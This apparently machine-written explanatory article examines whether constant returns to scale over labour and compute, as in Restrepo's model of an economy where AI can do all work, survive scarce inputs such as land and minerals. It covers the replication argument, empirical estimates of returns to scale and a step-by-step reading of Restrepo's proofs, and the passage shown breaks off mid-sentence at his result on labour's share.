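# Constant returns to scale when AI can do all work: labour, compute and scarce inputs

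## What does constant returns to scale over labour and compute mean?

An aggregate production function is a formula that gives an economy's total output from its total inputs, such as hours of work, machines and land. It has constant returns to scale when multiplying every input by some number multiplies output by the same number, so doubling every input doubles output. Growth models have used this assumption for decades, usually with labour and capital as the inputs. Some recent models of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do all the work that people do, apply it to labour and compute instead. Compute is the stock of computing resources, measured by the calculations it can perform per unit of time.

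One such model appears in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), a chapter by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo for a conference volume on the economics of transformative AI. Restrepo assumes that production has constant returns, that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and that the stock of compute grows without bound. He derives that output eventually grows at the same rate as compute, while labour's share of income falls towards zero.

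Restrepo's conference discussants, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), wrote in *Discussion* that constant returns over labour and compute alone "may be a strong assumption", because human work cannot readily produce some scarce inputs, which may continue to limit growth whatever AI can do. Their example is rare earth minerals, which supply metals used in magnets and electronics. They add in a footnote that Restrepo's results require AI to replace the use of materials, space and energy as well as labour. They also write that his function combines production with what consumers want, so constant returns could hold in production but fail in consumption, because people change what they buy as they grow richer.

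Restrepo finds that workers as a group earn more after AGI than before it, but this result depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce resources. He writes that the argument breaks down if the economy also relies on other finite resources, though he expects the damage to be limited, partly because AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. His July 2025 draft already included a version of the warning about other finite resources, three months before the published comment.

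Some people who think growth could be fast also raise this objection. Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI Literally*, argues that AGI could soon have output roughly doubling every year, but also lists land, energy and minerals as fixed inputs that must eventually hold growth back. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of the field, accept that a fixed input can in principle halt growth but think a hard limit of this kind is "unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future". The disagreement is mostly about how much the other inputs matter, and when.

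### Production functions and marginal products

In an economy with two inputs, capital (K, its machines and buildings) and labour (L), output might be Y = √(K × L). With 100 units of each input, output is 100. A formula like this groups all workers into L, all machines and buildings into K, and all products into Y. Groth (2016), in *Lecture notes in Economic Growth*, calls this a very simplified description but a useful first approach to many questions about whole economies.

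The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it while the other inputs stay the same. Adding a 101st worker to this economy raises output from 100 to about 100.5, so the marginal product of labour is about 0.5. With 200 workers and only 100 units of capital, the next worker adds about 0.35, because each worker has less capital to work with. Economists call this decline diminishing marginal product, and standard growth models assume it for both capital and labour.

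In competitive markets, marginal products also determine pay. A firm keeps hiring until the last worker adds only as much as the wage, so the wage equals the marginal product of labour. The rent on a machine equals the marginal product of capital for the same reason.

### Returns to scale

Diminishing marginal product is compatible with constant returns to scale, because the first concerns a change in one input and the second a change in all inputs together. In the same economy, 200 units of capital and 200 of labour produce exactly 200 units of output, even though adding workers alone raised output by less and less.

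The example belongs to the Cobb-Douglas family, Y = A × K^a × L^b, where A stands for the level of technology. Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas fitted the original to American data, with A = 1.01 and exponents of 0.25 on capital and 0.75 on labour; *Simultaneous Holotheticity and Bi-Hamiltonian Structures in Economic Growth Theory* (2026) retells the history. Doubling both inputs multiplies output by 2^(a+b), so everything depends on the sum of the exponents, a rule that *Backward Growth Accounting* (2025) also uses:

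- Exponents of 0.5 and 0.5 sum to 1. Doubling the inputs doubles output, which is constant returns.
- Exponents of 0.4 and 0.4 sum to 0.8. Doubling the inputs multiplies output by 1.74, which is decreasing returns.
- Exponents of 0.6 and 0.6 sum to 1.2. Doubling the inputs multiplies output by 2.30, which is increasing returns.

More generally, a function is homogeneous of degree d if F(λK, λL) = λ^d × F(K, L) for any positive number λ. Constant returns means d = 1. The usual argument for constant returns, known as replication, is that a second copy of a factory, with its own workers, should produce as much as the first.

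### Euler's theorem

Paying every input its marginal product might use up less than the whole of output, or more than there is. A theorem of Leonhard Euler gives the answer. Differentiate both sides of the definition above with respect to λ and then set λ = 1. The result is

F_K × K + F_L × L = d × Y,

where F_K and F_L are the marginal products of capital and labour. Under constant returns d is 1, and the payments add up to output exactly. In the economy with 100 units of each input, capital earns 0.5 × 100 and labour earns 0.5 × 100, which makes 100. Acemoglu (2024), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, draws the standard conclusion for the Solow model, the basic model of growth theory: wages plus capital income equal output, and firms make no profit.

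If the exponents on labour and compute are both 0.4, paying each input its marginal product takes 80% of output. The other 20% may go to the owner of an input that the formula leaves out. If both exponents are 0.6, the payments would come to 120% of output. An economy can't pay out more than it produces, so wages and rents cannot all equal marginal products.

A second consequence of constant returns for pay is that marginal products depend only on the ratio between the inputs, not on the size of the economy. With 200 units of capital and 200 of labour, the marginal product of labour is still 0.5. Restrepo uses Euler's theorem in his proofs to write total wages as output minus the income of compute.

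### Substitution between inputs

Two production functions with constant returns can differ greatly in how well one input makes up for a shortage of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this as the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital. If σ is 0.5, a 10% rise in the relative wage leads firms to use about 5% more capital per worker. Inputs are called complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

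The constant-elasticity (CES) function covers the whole range:

Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on capital. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches the Cobb-Douglas function K^a × L^(1−a). Every function in the family has constant returns, and with a = 0.5 and 100 units of each input, they all give an output of 100. Their outputs differ when only one input grows, as in the table, where labour stays at 100 while capital rises to 1,000.

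| σ | Output with K = 1,000 and L = 100 | Ceiling on output with L = 100, for any amount of capital | Output with K = 1,000 and no labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 182 | 200 | 0 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 316 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 433 | none | 250 |
| infinite (perfect substitutes) | 550 | none | 500 |

An input is essential if output is zero without it, however much there is of the others. In the table, labour is essential whenever σ is 1 or less. The Cobb-Douglas case (σ = 1) is unusual because output is zero without labour, but with any labour at all, enough capital can raise output to any level.

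The elasticity also determines how income is divided between inputs. In a competitive Cobb-Douglas economy, each input's share of income equals its exponent. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses this property in a reply to Restrepo that drops a different premise, that computers can do all physical work. When σ is below 1, the share of the input that becomes relatively scarce grows. With σ = 0.5, the rise in capital from 100 to 1,000 increases labour's share from 50% to 91%; with σ = 2, the same rise reduces it to 24%. Trammell and Korinek take the elasticity between labour and capital in today's economy to be at most 1.

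### Balanced growth

On a balanced growth path, output and capital grow at constant rates and each input's share of income stays constant. Industrial economies have come fairly close to this. In 1957, Nicholas Kaldor identified two regularities, a roughly constant long-run growth rate of output per person and a roughly constant labour share. Trammell and Korinek note how well both have held up since.

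In the textbook explanation, population is constant and better technology makes each worker about 2% more effective each year. If people save a constant fraction of their income, capital grows at the same rate as output. With constant returns, both then grow at the same rate as effective labour, so the ratios between the three stay constant, and so do the income shares.

Restrepo's economy does not behave like this, since in the limit all income goes to compute. Because there is no balanced growth path, Thompson and colleagues ask whether the standard assumptions about production functions, including constant returns, still apply.

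### Constant returns over which inputs?

A claim of constant returns is incomplete until it names the inputs. Under Acemoglu's definition, a function can be homogeneous in two of its inputs while a third stays fixed. The Solow model, for example, has constant returns in capital and labour, with technology held fixed. This is reasonable because any number of firms can use the same knowledge at once, just as a second kitchen can use the same recipe as the first. The same reasoning doesn't apply to ore, because a tonne used by one factory can't be used by another.

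Restrepo states his assumption in terms of work. His economy has a long list of tasks, and the amount of task ω that gets done is

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/c(ω).

Here L(ω) is the human labour on the task, Q(ω) is the compute, and c(ω), which Restrepo writes as α(ω), is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. If c(ω) is 4, then 10 workers and 40 units of compute complete 20 units of work. In Restrepo's definition, an economy has AGI once c(ω) is finite for every kind of work. Computers could then do all work, but some may stay with people because automating it may not be worth the compute. Output is a function F of the amounts of all the tasks, and F has constant returns. Since labour and compute are the only inputs to any task, doubling both on every task doubles the amount of every task, which doubles output. Output therefore has constant returns to scale over labour and compute.

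Suppose now that production also needs a scarce input, M, which labour and compute cannot produce in the quantity wanted. Land, ore and sunlight are candidates. Trammell and Korinek handle this case by combining a constant-returns function of capital and labour with a fixed factor, in Cobb-Douglas form. The simplest version for labour and compute is

Y = (Q + L)^(1−m) × M^m.

In this example, one unit of compute replaces one worker in every task. The weight of the scarce input, m, is 0.05. This is at the upper end for natural resources today, whose share of income Trammell and Korinek put below 5%. The example starts with 20 units of labour, 80 of compute and 100 of the scarce input.

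| | Labour (L) | Compute (Q) | Scarce input (M) | Output (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| All three inputs doubled | 40 | 160 | 200 | 200 |
| Only labour and compute doubled | 40 | 160 | 100 | 193.2 |

This formula has constant returns to scale over all three inputs (degree 1) but decreasing returns over labour and compute alone (degree 0.95). At the start, labour and compute each have a marginal product of 0.95, so labour earns 19 and compute earns 76. The scarce input, M, has a marginal product of 0.05 and earns 5. These incomes add up to the full output of 100, as Euler's theorem requires when the degree is 1. For labour and compute alone, the theorem gives 95, and the remaining 5 goes to the owners of M. If m were zero, the formula would reduce to Y = Q + L, which has constant returns over labour and compute and leaves no income for the owners of M.

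Conversely, any function f(Q, L) with decreasing returns can be turned into one with constant returns by adding a third input, M, and defining g(Q, L, M) = M × f(Q/M, L/M). Doubling all three inputs leaves the two ratios unchanged and doubles the M in front, so g has constant returns, and when M is 1, g equals f. Starting from f = (Q + L)^0.95 gives exactly the formula in the example. Decreasing returns over labour and compute are therefore mathematically the same as constant returns with one more input in fixed supply, so an economist can accept the replication argument in full and still agree with Thompson and colleagues.

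We still have to decide which inputs belong in Q and which in M. Many inputs besides chips, such as power plants and machines, are accumulable, meaning that an economy can increase their stock by investing output in them. Restrepo sometimes treats Q as a bundle of energy and computing resources, which computers use for both physical and mental work. Under that definition, a new power plant adds to Q, but the land under it is still part of M.

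## Why do economists assume constant returns, and what have they measured?

Economists usually justify constant returns with a thought experiment called the replication argument, and statistical estimates mostly agree with it. But both concern a full list of inputs, including land and materials, whereas Restrepo's model requires constant returns over labour and compute alone.

### The replication argument

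Suppose a company has a factory that makes 1,000 computers a day and wants to make 2,000. It can buy a similar site across the road, put up the same building, install the same machines, hire equally skilled workers and order the same parts. The second factory is just like the first, so it should also make 1,000 computers a day. The company has then doubled every input and doubled its output.

The company can reuse its computer design. Economists call an input rival if using it in one place prevents its use elsewhere, as with workers, machines and land. Designs and other ideas are non-rival, so the replication argument implies constant returns to rival inputs only.

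This raises the question of who pays for ideas. The economist Dietrich Vollrath, in a 2015 post excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, lists three statements:

- Output has constant returns to scale in rival inputs.
- Ideas and other non-rival inputs receive some of the output.
- Rival inputs earn their marginal products.

At most two of these can be true. By Euler's theorem, constant returns and marginal-product pay together use up all of output, which leaves nothing for the owners of ideas. Paul Romer, who won a Nobel prize for a theory of growth through new ideas, keeps constant returns. In his theory, owners of ideas earn an income because they have market power, and rival inputs earn less than their marginal products. Restrepo's model has constant returns and marginal-product pay, so owners of ideas earn nothing.

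The replication argument works only if a company copies every rival input, including any it doesn't pay for, such as the river that cools its factory. It also works only for whole copies. A country with one railway tunnel can build a second, but it can't build half a tunnel to carry half the trains. Constant returns at every scale therefore require finely divisible inputs.

A company that doubles every input can at least double its output by building a second identical factory, but it may find a better use for the extra inputs. For example, a pipe with twice the diameter and the same wall thickness takes about twice as much steel, but its opening has four times the area. The replication argument therefore rules out decreasing returns when all inputs are included, but returns could still be increasing.

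The argument fails for labour and compute alone because they are not the only inputs. A company that doubles the chips and staff of a data centre also needs a second site, more copper and more electricity. Even if compute includes power plants, land and copper ore are still missing. This is why doubling labour and compute in the running example raised output only to 193.2.

A company can usually buy a second site from someone else. An economy that already uses all its sites can't add more this way, because each purchase leaves less land for other companies. Constant returns can therefore hold for every company and still fail for the economy as a whole.

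In the 1956 paper that introduced the Solow model, Robert Solow wrote that assuming constant returns in capital and labour amounts to assuming that the economy has no scarce resource, such as land, that it cannot increase. With scarce land, he added, the model would have decreasing returns in capital and labour.

The replication argument also appears in work on AI. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) model an economy in which AI can replace workers, so output depends only on technology and capital: Y = A × K^β. They cite replication as the standard reason for setting β to 1, but that value is justified only if K includes every rival input or the others don't matter much. They argue that very fast growth is possible even with a somewhat lower β, and they list land and energy among the inputs that might hold growth back.

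### How economists estimate returns to scale

The basic way to measure returns to scale is to compare the growth of output with the growth of inputs. If an industry's inputs grow by 10% and its output grows by 10.3% with no change in technology, returns to scale are 1.03. When inputs grow at different rates, economists average the growth rates, weighting each input by its share of costs.

But companies often expand when their technology improves, so a simple comparison attributes to the extra inputs some of the output that came from better technology. To avoid this, Basu and Fernald (1993), in *Constant Returns and Small Markups in U.S. Manufacturing*, looked at changes in inputs that followed events unrelated to technology, namely changes in oil prices, defence spending and the political party of the president. For 21 US manufacturing industries between 1959 and 1984, their preferred estimate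 of returns to scale was about 1.02 or 1.03, which was statistically indistinguishable from 1.

Their paper was a reply to Robert Hall, who had found strongly increasing returns in US manufacturing. With Hall's data, Basu and Fernald got an estimate of 1.17. They traced most of the difference to his measure of output. Hall used value added, which is output minus the cost of purchased materials and energy, and compared it with labour and capital only. When companies charge more than their marginal cost, materials add more to output than companies pay for them. Subtracting only their cost leaves part of the materials' contribution in value added, where it looks like a contribution from labour and capital. Because companies use more materials when they use more labour and capital, this made returns look higher than they were.

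Leaving out a scarce input can mislead in the same way. Suppose the scarce input M in the running example had always grown as fast as labour and compute. Output would have grown at that rate too, and a study that ignored M would find returns of exactly 1 over labour and compute. If M had grown half as fast, the study would find 0.975. In both cases the true figure with M held fixed is 0.95. A finding of constant returns over a short list of inputs may only mean that the missing inputs have so far grown as fast as the measured ones.

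### The estimates

*Returns to Scale in U.S. Production* (Basu and Fernald, 1997) later extended the pair's work beyond manufacturing, with data for 1959 to 1989, and again found roughly constant returns in a typical industry. More recent studies cover other periods and countries. *Returns to Scale in U.S. Production, Redux* (Ahmad, Fernald and Khan, 2019) returned to the American data. *Returns to scale* (McAdam, Meinen and colleagues, 2024) used company accounts from Belgium, France, Italy, Portugal and Spain. *Scale Economies and Aggregate Productivity* (Kariel and Savagar, 2024) used a survey of British companies that covers about two-thirds of the value added in the economy.

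| Study | Data | Estimated returns to scale |
|---|---|---|
| Basu and Fernald, 1993 | 21 US manufacturing industries, 1959–1984 | 1.02 to 1.03 |
| Basu and Fernald, 1997 | US industries, 1959–1989 | About 1 in a typical industry |
| Ahmad and colleagues | US private economy, about 30 years, two datasets | 1 or slightly less |
| McAdam and colleagues | Over 2 million companies in five euro-area countries, 2008–2018 | 0.98 on average, from 0.74 to 1.18 across industries |
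| Kariel and Savagar | About 50,000 UK companies a year, 1997–2021 | 1.03 to 1.09, rising over time |

The averages are fairly close to 1, but individual industries vary. In the European data, 32% of industries had decreasing returns and 10% had increasing returns. Manufacturing, transport and information technology tended to have high estimates, while hotels, restaurants and professional services had lower ones.

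Many of the low estimates may arise because McAdam and colleagues could see each company's revenue but not its prices. If a company has to cut its price to sell more, its revenue rises by less than its output, and its returns to scale look lower than they are. When they allowed for this, the range across industries narrowed to between 0.98 and 1.08, and only 3% of industries still had decreasing returns.

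The British estimates suggest that returns to scale have been rising. Kariel and Savagar connect this with technologies such as cloud computing and business software, which make it cheaper for companies to expand. They calculate that higher returns alone would have raised British productivity by about 20% between 2000 and 2019, but companies' growing power to raise prices offset most of the gain. Returns also seem to differ between companies in the same industry. *Scalable versus Productive Technologies*, which uses data from thirteen countries, reports higher returns in larger companies.

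Ahmad and colleagues checked their results in another way, using profits. Returns to scale equal average cost divided by marginal cost. It follows that

returns to scale = (price / marginal cost) × (1 − profit as a share of revenue).

If prices were 30% above marginal cost and profits were 5% of revenue, returns to scale would be 1.3 × 0.95, or about 1.24. Some studies find markups this large. Ahmad and colleagues reply that such markups would imply increasing returns that do not show up in the aggregate data. Their own estimates imply a markup of about 12%.

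### From industries to the whole economy

Restrepo's assumption concerns the whole economy, for which the estimates are less reliable. Basu and Fernald found in 1997 that measured returns rise when they combine industries into larger groups. They attribute this to differences between producers. Suppose two industries are the same size, and one has returns of 1.1 and the other 0.9. In a boom, the first increases its inputs by 15% and the second by 5%, so their outputs rise by 16.5% and 4.5%. Total inputs rise by 10% and total output by 10.5%, which gives measured returns of 1.05. The average of the two industries' returns is only 1, and the extra 0.05 arises because inputs grew faster in the industry with higher returns.

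It is also hard to separate scale from technology using data for the whole economy. Cole and Ohanian (1999), in *Aggregate Returns to Scale*, assumed a range of values for returns to scale, from strongly decreasing to strongly increasing, and calculated the changes in technology that each value would imply. These changes were nearly identical, with correlations close to 1, so we can learn very little from standard data on output and inputs about which value is right.

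Basu (2018), in *Returns to Scale Measurement*, adds that returns to scale are difficult even to define, because they may depend on the level of aggregation and the time period. A company that can't add a building within a year may be able to add several within ten.

All this makes it hard to detect the effect of a scarce input. In the running example, a fixed M reduces returns over labour and compute from 1 to 0.95. The British and European averages in the table differ by at least 0.05.

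Cole and Ohanian also mention that large countries don't seem to be systematically more productive than small ones, a rough comparison that avoids some of these problems. This fits constant returns, but large countries usually have more land and minerals as well as more people, so it is again evidence about what happens when all inputs increase together.

### Why land and natural resources are often missing

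Few of these studies treat land as a separate input. In 1993, Basu and Fernald preferred data that counted land as part of capital, along with machines and buildings, and they assumed that no input was fixed. Ore and fuel enter their estimates through the materials and energy that companies buy. An estimate of 1.02 therefore describes how output changes when an industry increases all these inputs together.

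Economists often leave land and resources out of growth models because the owners of these inputs receive a small part of total income. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources below 5%. Ákos Valentinyi and Berthold Herrendorf estimated in 2008 that land earned about 5% of income in the US economy as a whole and about 18% in agriculture. If land and other resources each earned close to 5% and did not overlap, the scarce input's weight in the running example should be nearer 0.1 than 0.05. Doubling labour and compute would then raise output to 187 instead of 193.

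These shares are much smaller than companies' spending on materials. Most of the price of steel pays for miners, furnaces, fuel and transport, which an automated economy could supply with more compute and machines. Only the payment for the ore in the ground goes to the owner of a scarce input.

In a competitive economy, an input's share of income measures how much output responds to a small change in that input. If land earns 5% of income, losing 1% of the land reduces output by about 0.05%. This small effect is a good reason to ignore land when studying a few years of ordinary growth. Income shares are much less useful for predicting the effects of large changes, since an economy that lost all its land would lose far more than 5% of its output.

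### Why the estimates may not apply after full automation

The proportions between inputs have changed little in the data economists use. Kariel and Savagar report that British capital was worth 1.95 years of output in 2000 and 1.96 in 2019, while labour's share of value added went from 63.0% to 62.5%. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, compute grows without limit relative to human labour. If land and minerals are also needed, compute grows without limit relative to them too.

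Three versions of the running example show how much this matters. In the first, M plays no part, so Y = Q + L. The second is the Cobb-Douglas formula from before, with a weight of 0.05 on M. The third has the same weight but makes M harder to replace, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5:

Y = 1 / [0.95/(Q + L) + 0.05/M].

All three start with an output of 100. M stays at 100 throughout.

| Growth in labour and compute combined | Output if M plays no part | Output with σ = 1 | Output with σ = 0.5 |
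|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 110.0 | 109.5 | 109.5 |
| Doubling | 200 | 193 | 190 |
| 1,000-fold | 100,000 | 70,800 | 1,963 |

After 10% growth, the three outputs are within half a percent of each other, and the two formulas that include M differ by about 0.02%. No study of returns to scale is precise enough to tell those two apart, but after 1,000-fold growth, one gives 36 times as much output as the other. In both formulas, M's share of income starts at 5% and returns over labour and compute start at 0.95, so even perfect measurements of these two numbers would not show which formula is right.

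Evidence on how easily producers can replace scarce inputs would help more, but most of it also comes from economies in which people do most of the work. Erdil and Besiroglu, who think very fast growth is plausible, acknowledge that predicting it "requires extrapolating economic models beyond their empirically validated domains".

### Can total compute be a single input?

A more basic objection to all aggregate production functions is that a formula based on totals may not exist. Output depends on which companies have which machines as well as on the total number of machines, so two economies with the same totals could produce different amounts.

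Franklin Fisher worked out in the 1960s when this problem goes away. He considered companies with constant returns whose machines stay where they are, while workers move to wherever they produce the most. A single total for capital then exists only if a machine in one company is equivalent to some fixed number of machines in another, whatever the number of workers. Jesus Felipe and Fisher concluded in a 2003 survey that real economies almost never meet conditions like these.

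In a 2019 paper on the microeconomic foundations of aggregate production functions, David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi start with many producers who buy from one another. They define the aggregate production function as the economy's total output for given supplies of every basic input. Each kind of capital can be a separate input, so they don't need to add different kinds together. The economy-wide elasticities of substitution then follow from the details of the individual producers, and can change as the economy does.

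Constant returns holds up fairly well under this approach. If every producer has constant returns, doubling every basic input allows each producer to double its output. The whole economy then has constant returns too, unless people change what they buy as they grow richer, a possibility Thompson and colleagues raise. But the list of basic inputs must be complete, and it may be very long.

The aggregation problem also applies to compute, because chips differ. Suppose chip A performs twice as many calculations per second as chip B but has the same amount of memory. One A does the work of two Bs on a task limited by calculation speed, but of only one B on a task limited by memory. An economy with 20 A chips therefore has the same total compute as one with 40 B chips, but can do only half as much of the memory-limited task. In Restrepo's model, the compute cost c(ω) can vary between tasks but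 not also between chips, so the model can't represent this difference.

The problem matters less for returns to scale than for growth in general, because if an economy doubles its stock of every type of chip, any sensible measure of total compute doubles. The problem matters more if the mix of chips changes as the stock grows, for example because a shortage of one metal limits the supply of memory.

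Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, treat compute as a single input. They convert each year's American investment in computers into calculations per second at that year's prices, add up the results and subtract depreciation. They think a physical unit is easier to defend than the usual method of adding up different kinds of capital by monetary value. The choice makes a large difference because the falling price of computation accounts for nearly all the growth in their measure.

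They then explain progress in AI research with a Cobb-Douglas function of compute and researchers, which is unusually close to the kind of function at issue here. The exponent on compute is 0.2, so doubling compute every two years would by itself double research output every ten years. They find that papers and patents have grown at about this rate.

The good fit isn't evidence for constant returns, however, because Douglas and Verstyuk assumed that the two exponents sum to 1 instead of estimating each separately. They took the exponent on labour, 0.8, from the share of research organisations' value added that goes to pay, and gave compute the remaining 0.2.

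## How does the assumption make output proportional to compute?

Restrepo's proofs that output eventually becomes proportional to compute need constant returns at three points. They also rely on a separate assumption that doubling the compute used for any single task doubles how much of that task gets done.

### The two premises

In Restrepo's model, output is a function F of the amount of each task done, X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/c(ω). Each person has one skill, which lets them do certain tasks. Competition allocates people and compute among tasks in the way that maximizes output.

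Restrepo assumes AGI and unlimited growth in compute. Once the amount of compute needed for a task, c(ω), becomes finite, it must also settle at a positive level. The proofs don't require compute to grow at any particular rate.

The AGI premise is most doubtful for work where customers value a human presence. Restrepo replies that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human. He imagines an AI therapist that is available at any hour, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired. Such a system might be far too expensive to use, but its cost would be finite. Thompson and colleagues find it hard to believe that compute could replace people in professional sport, where spectators pay to see human effort.

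As evidence that compute will keep growing, Restrepo notes that the world's computing capacity rose from 10^15 operations per second in 1980 to 10^18 in 2007, and he puts it at about 10^21 now. Thompson and colleagues reply that much of the past growth came from better chips, and that this source of growth is weakening. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year around the turn of the century but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Better algorithms can compensate by reducing c(ω). According to figures they cite, algorithmic improvements between 2014 and 2023 were worth a 22,000-fold increase in the compute used to train language models. But algorithms have limits too, and without further gains in efficiency, more compute would cost proportionally more money. Restrepo takes the growth of Q as given, so his model can't show whether anyone would find this spending worthwhile.

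### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo calls a task a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless either the amount of the task or its marginal product also grows without limit. He suggests producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, advancing science and keeping order as likely examples. A task is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both the amount of the task and its marginal product stay limited. He suggests that crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of academic economists, among others, may be supplementary.

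An input can be a bottleneck without being essential. In a CES function with an elasticity of substitution of 2, output is possible without labour, but the marginal product of a fixed amount of labour still rises without limit as capital grows, so labour is a bottleneck by Restrepo's definition. Labour is also a bottleneck at every other finite elasticity in the CES family. Work is supplementary only if its value stays limited however rich the economy becomes, which is a demanding condition.

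Thompson and colleagues show that the condition can hold for every task at once. In their example, tasks are imperfect substitutes, but the marginal product of a neglected task never rises above a fixed level, so expanding any one task is enough for unlimited growth. They conclude that AGI could be defined more weakly, as AI that can do some set of tasks that can raise output without limit by themselves. Under this definition, people could still hold other jobs, such as being athletes.

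### An economy with two tasks

Suppose output is √(X1 × X2), where X1 is office work and X2 is manual work. Replacing one person takes 1 unit of compute in office work and 4 units in manual work. There are 100 people, and all of them can do either task.

Without any compute, 50 people do each task and output is 50. The first computers do office work, where each unit of compute replaces a whole person, and people move to manual work. Once there are 100 units of compute, computers do all the office work and people do all the manual work.

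Between 100 and 400 units of compute, this division of labour stays the same and output is √(Q × 100), so four times as much compute only doubles output. As office work grows while manual work stays at 100, each extra unit of manual work would add more output. At Q = 400, it would add four times as much as an extra unit of office work, so it becomes worth using 4 units of compute to do one unit of manual work.

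Above 400, computers do both tasks and people continue to do manual work alongside them. Output is

Y = Q/4 + 100.

| Compute (Q) | Office work (X1) | Manual work (X2) | Output (Y) | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 400 | 400 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 2,200 | 550 | 1,100 | 9% |
| 40,000 | 20,200 | 5,050 | 10,100 | 1% |

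Labour and compute now add to each other instead of multiplying. Restrepo proves this for any production function that meets his conditions.

### Why computers end up doing every bottleneck task

Proposition 1 states that the economy eventually uses compute for all bottleneck work, while some supplementary work may stay with people. Restrepo first shows that output has no ceiling. He considers a crude plan that ignores human labour and divides compute equally among the N tasks. Task ω receives Q/N units of compute, which do Q/(N × c(ω)) units of work. The best plan must produce at least as much as this one, so

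Y ≥ F({Q/(N × c(ω))}) = Q × F({1/(N × c(ω))}),

where the curly brackets stand for the list of all tasks.

**The equality is the first step that uses constant returns.** Every amount on the list contains the factor Q, and constant returns let us move Q outside F, leaving a positive number that doesn't depend on Q. In the two-task economy, the crude plan gives an output of Q/4. If F were homogeneous of degree 0.95, the factor outside would be Q^0.95. Output would still grow without limit, but the bound would no longer be proportional to compute.

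The published proof has a small error here. It uses the final, lowest compute requirements in the bound, which makes the bound too high while those requirements are still falling. Using the requirements at a fixed date after AI can do every task corrects this.

Since output has no ceiling, the definition of a bottleneck implies that either the amount of a bottleneck task or its marginal product grows without limit. If the amount does, computers must be doing some of the task, because the number of people is fixed. If the marginal product does, an extra unit of the task eventually becomes worth more than the c(ω) units of compute it requires, and the economy moves compute to it. The second argument holds only if the value of compute elsewhere doesn't also rise without limit. Restrepo also mentions constant returns here, but the lemma he uses requires only diminishing returns.

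The result is consistent with comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that two countries gain from trade when each concentrates on what it does relatively well. In the two-task economy, people and computers each do one task when there are between 100 and 400 units of compute. As compute grows, the output of the computers' task rises while the output of the people's task does not, until it becomes worthwhile to use some compute for manual work too. Above 400 units, people still specialise in manual work, and computers do both tasks. Restrepo notes that Ricardo's own example also requires only one of the two countries to specialise.

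Proposition 1 gives no date. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do. It estimates that people will remain cheaper for some of these tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halves every year.

### Pooling labour and compute

Proposition 2 gives the formula for output in the long run. It is easiest to derive when all work is a bottleneck, so that computers do at least some of every task. A person doing task ω then saves c(ω) units of compute. Labour and compute therefore form a single pool,

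R = Q + the sum of c(ω) × L(ω) over all tasks,

which the economy can spend on any task at a price of c(ω) per unit of work.

**Applying constant returns a second time shows that output is proportional to this pool.** Let A be the highest output that a pool of 1 can produce. With a pool of R, the economy can multiply every task in the plan that achieves this by R, which gives an output of A × R. If another plan produced more, dividing all its tasks by R would produce more than A from a pool of 1. That contradicts the definition of A, so output is exactly A × R.

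The pool is largest when people do the most compute-intensive work that their skills allow. Restrepo calls the amount of compute needed to do this work the compute-equivalent units of the skill. In the two-task economy, everyone does manual work and adds the equivalent of 4 units of compute, so the pool, R, is Q + 400. Output is highest when half of the pool goes to each task. This gives R/2 units of office work, R/8 units of manual work and an output of R/4, or Q/4 + 100.

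This result depends little on how easily one task can replace another. If office work and manual work were strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, each unit of the pool would produce 0.22 units of output instead of 0.25, but output would still be proportional to the pool. Complementarity slows growth when one of the inputs cannot grow, but here compute can increase every input in F.

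### Work that stays with people

The formula needs an extra term if some supplementary work always stays with people. Suppose the two-task economy also has 20 musicians, who can't do any other work. A concert never adds more than 1 unit to output, however rich the economy becomes. (Adding X1 × X3/(X1 + X3) to output, where X3 is the number of concerts, sets this limit and preserves constant returns.) If replacing a musician takes 10 units of compute, which could produce 2.5 units of output elsewhere, nobody will use computers for concerts. Output approaches Q/4 + 100 + 20.

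To prove this in general, Restrepo subtracts the income of the pool from total output. Let V be what remains:

V = Y − A × R,

where A is now the marginal product of the pool and may change as compute grows.

The third use of constant returns is to apply Euler's theorem, which implies that V equals the total wages of the people doing human-only tasks. Each of these people earns less than A × c(ω), since otherwise compute would do the task. The number of people is fixed and A can't rise, so V has an upper limit. Restrepo also shows that V never falls as compute grows, so it converges to a finite value.

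He then divides output by the size of the pool:

Y/R = A + V/R.

As compute grows, V/R approaches zero. But the lower bound from the first proof keeps Y/R above some positive number, so A must approach a positive number. Each extra unit of compute therefore continues to add a roughly constant amount to output.

Without constant returns, V would also include the income of any input that F leaves out. In the running example with a scarce input, this income is 5% of output. It grows with output, so V has no upper limit, and the marginal product of compute falls towards zero.

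### Growth and labour's share

Proposition 3, that output eventually grows at the same rate as compute, follows from the formula. Labour contributes a fixed amount, which is a shrinking share of output as compute grows. In the two-task economy, doubling compute from 400 to 800 raises output by 50%, while doubling it from 40,000 to 80,000 raises output by 99%. This growth requires no other technological progress. If AI also does scientific research, output grows faster than compute.

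Proposition 5 states that labour's share of income falls to zero. Restrepo shows that the share can't exceed

H/(Q + H),

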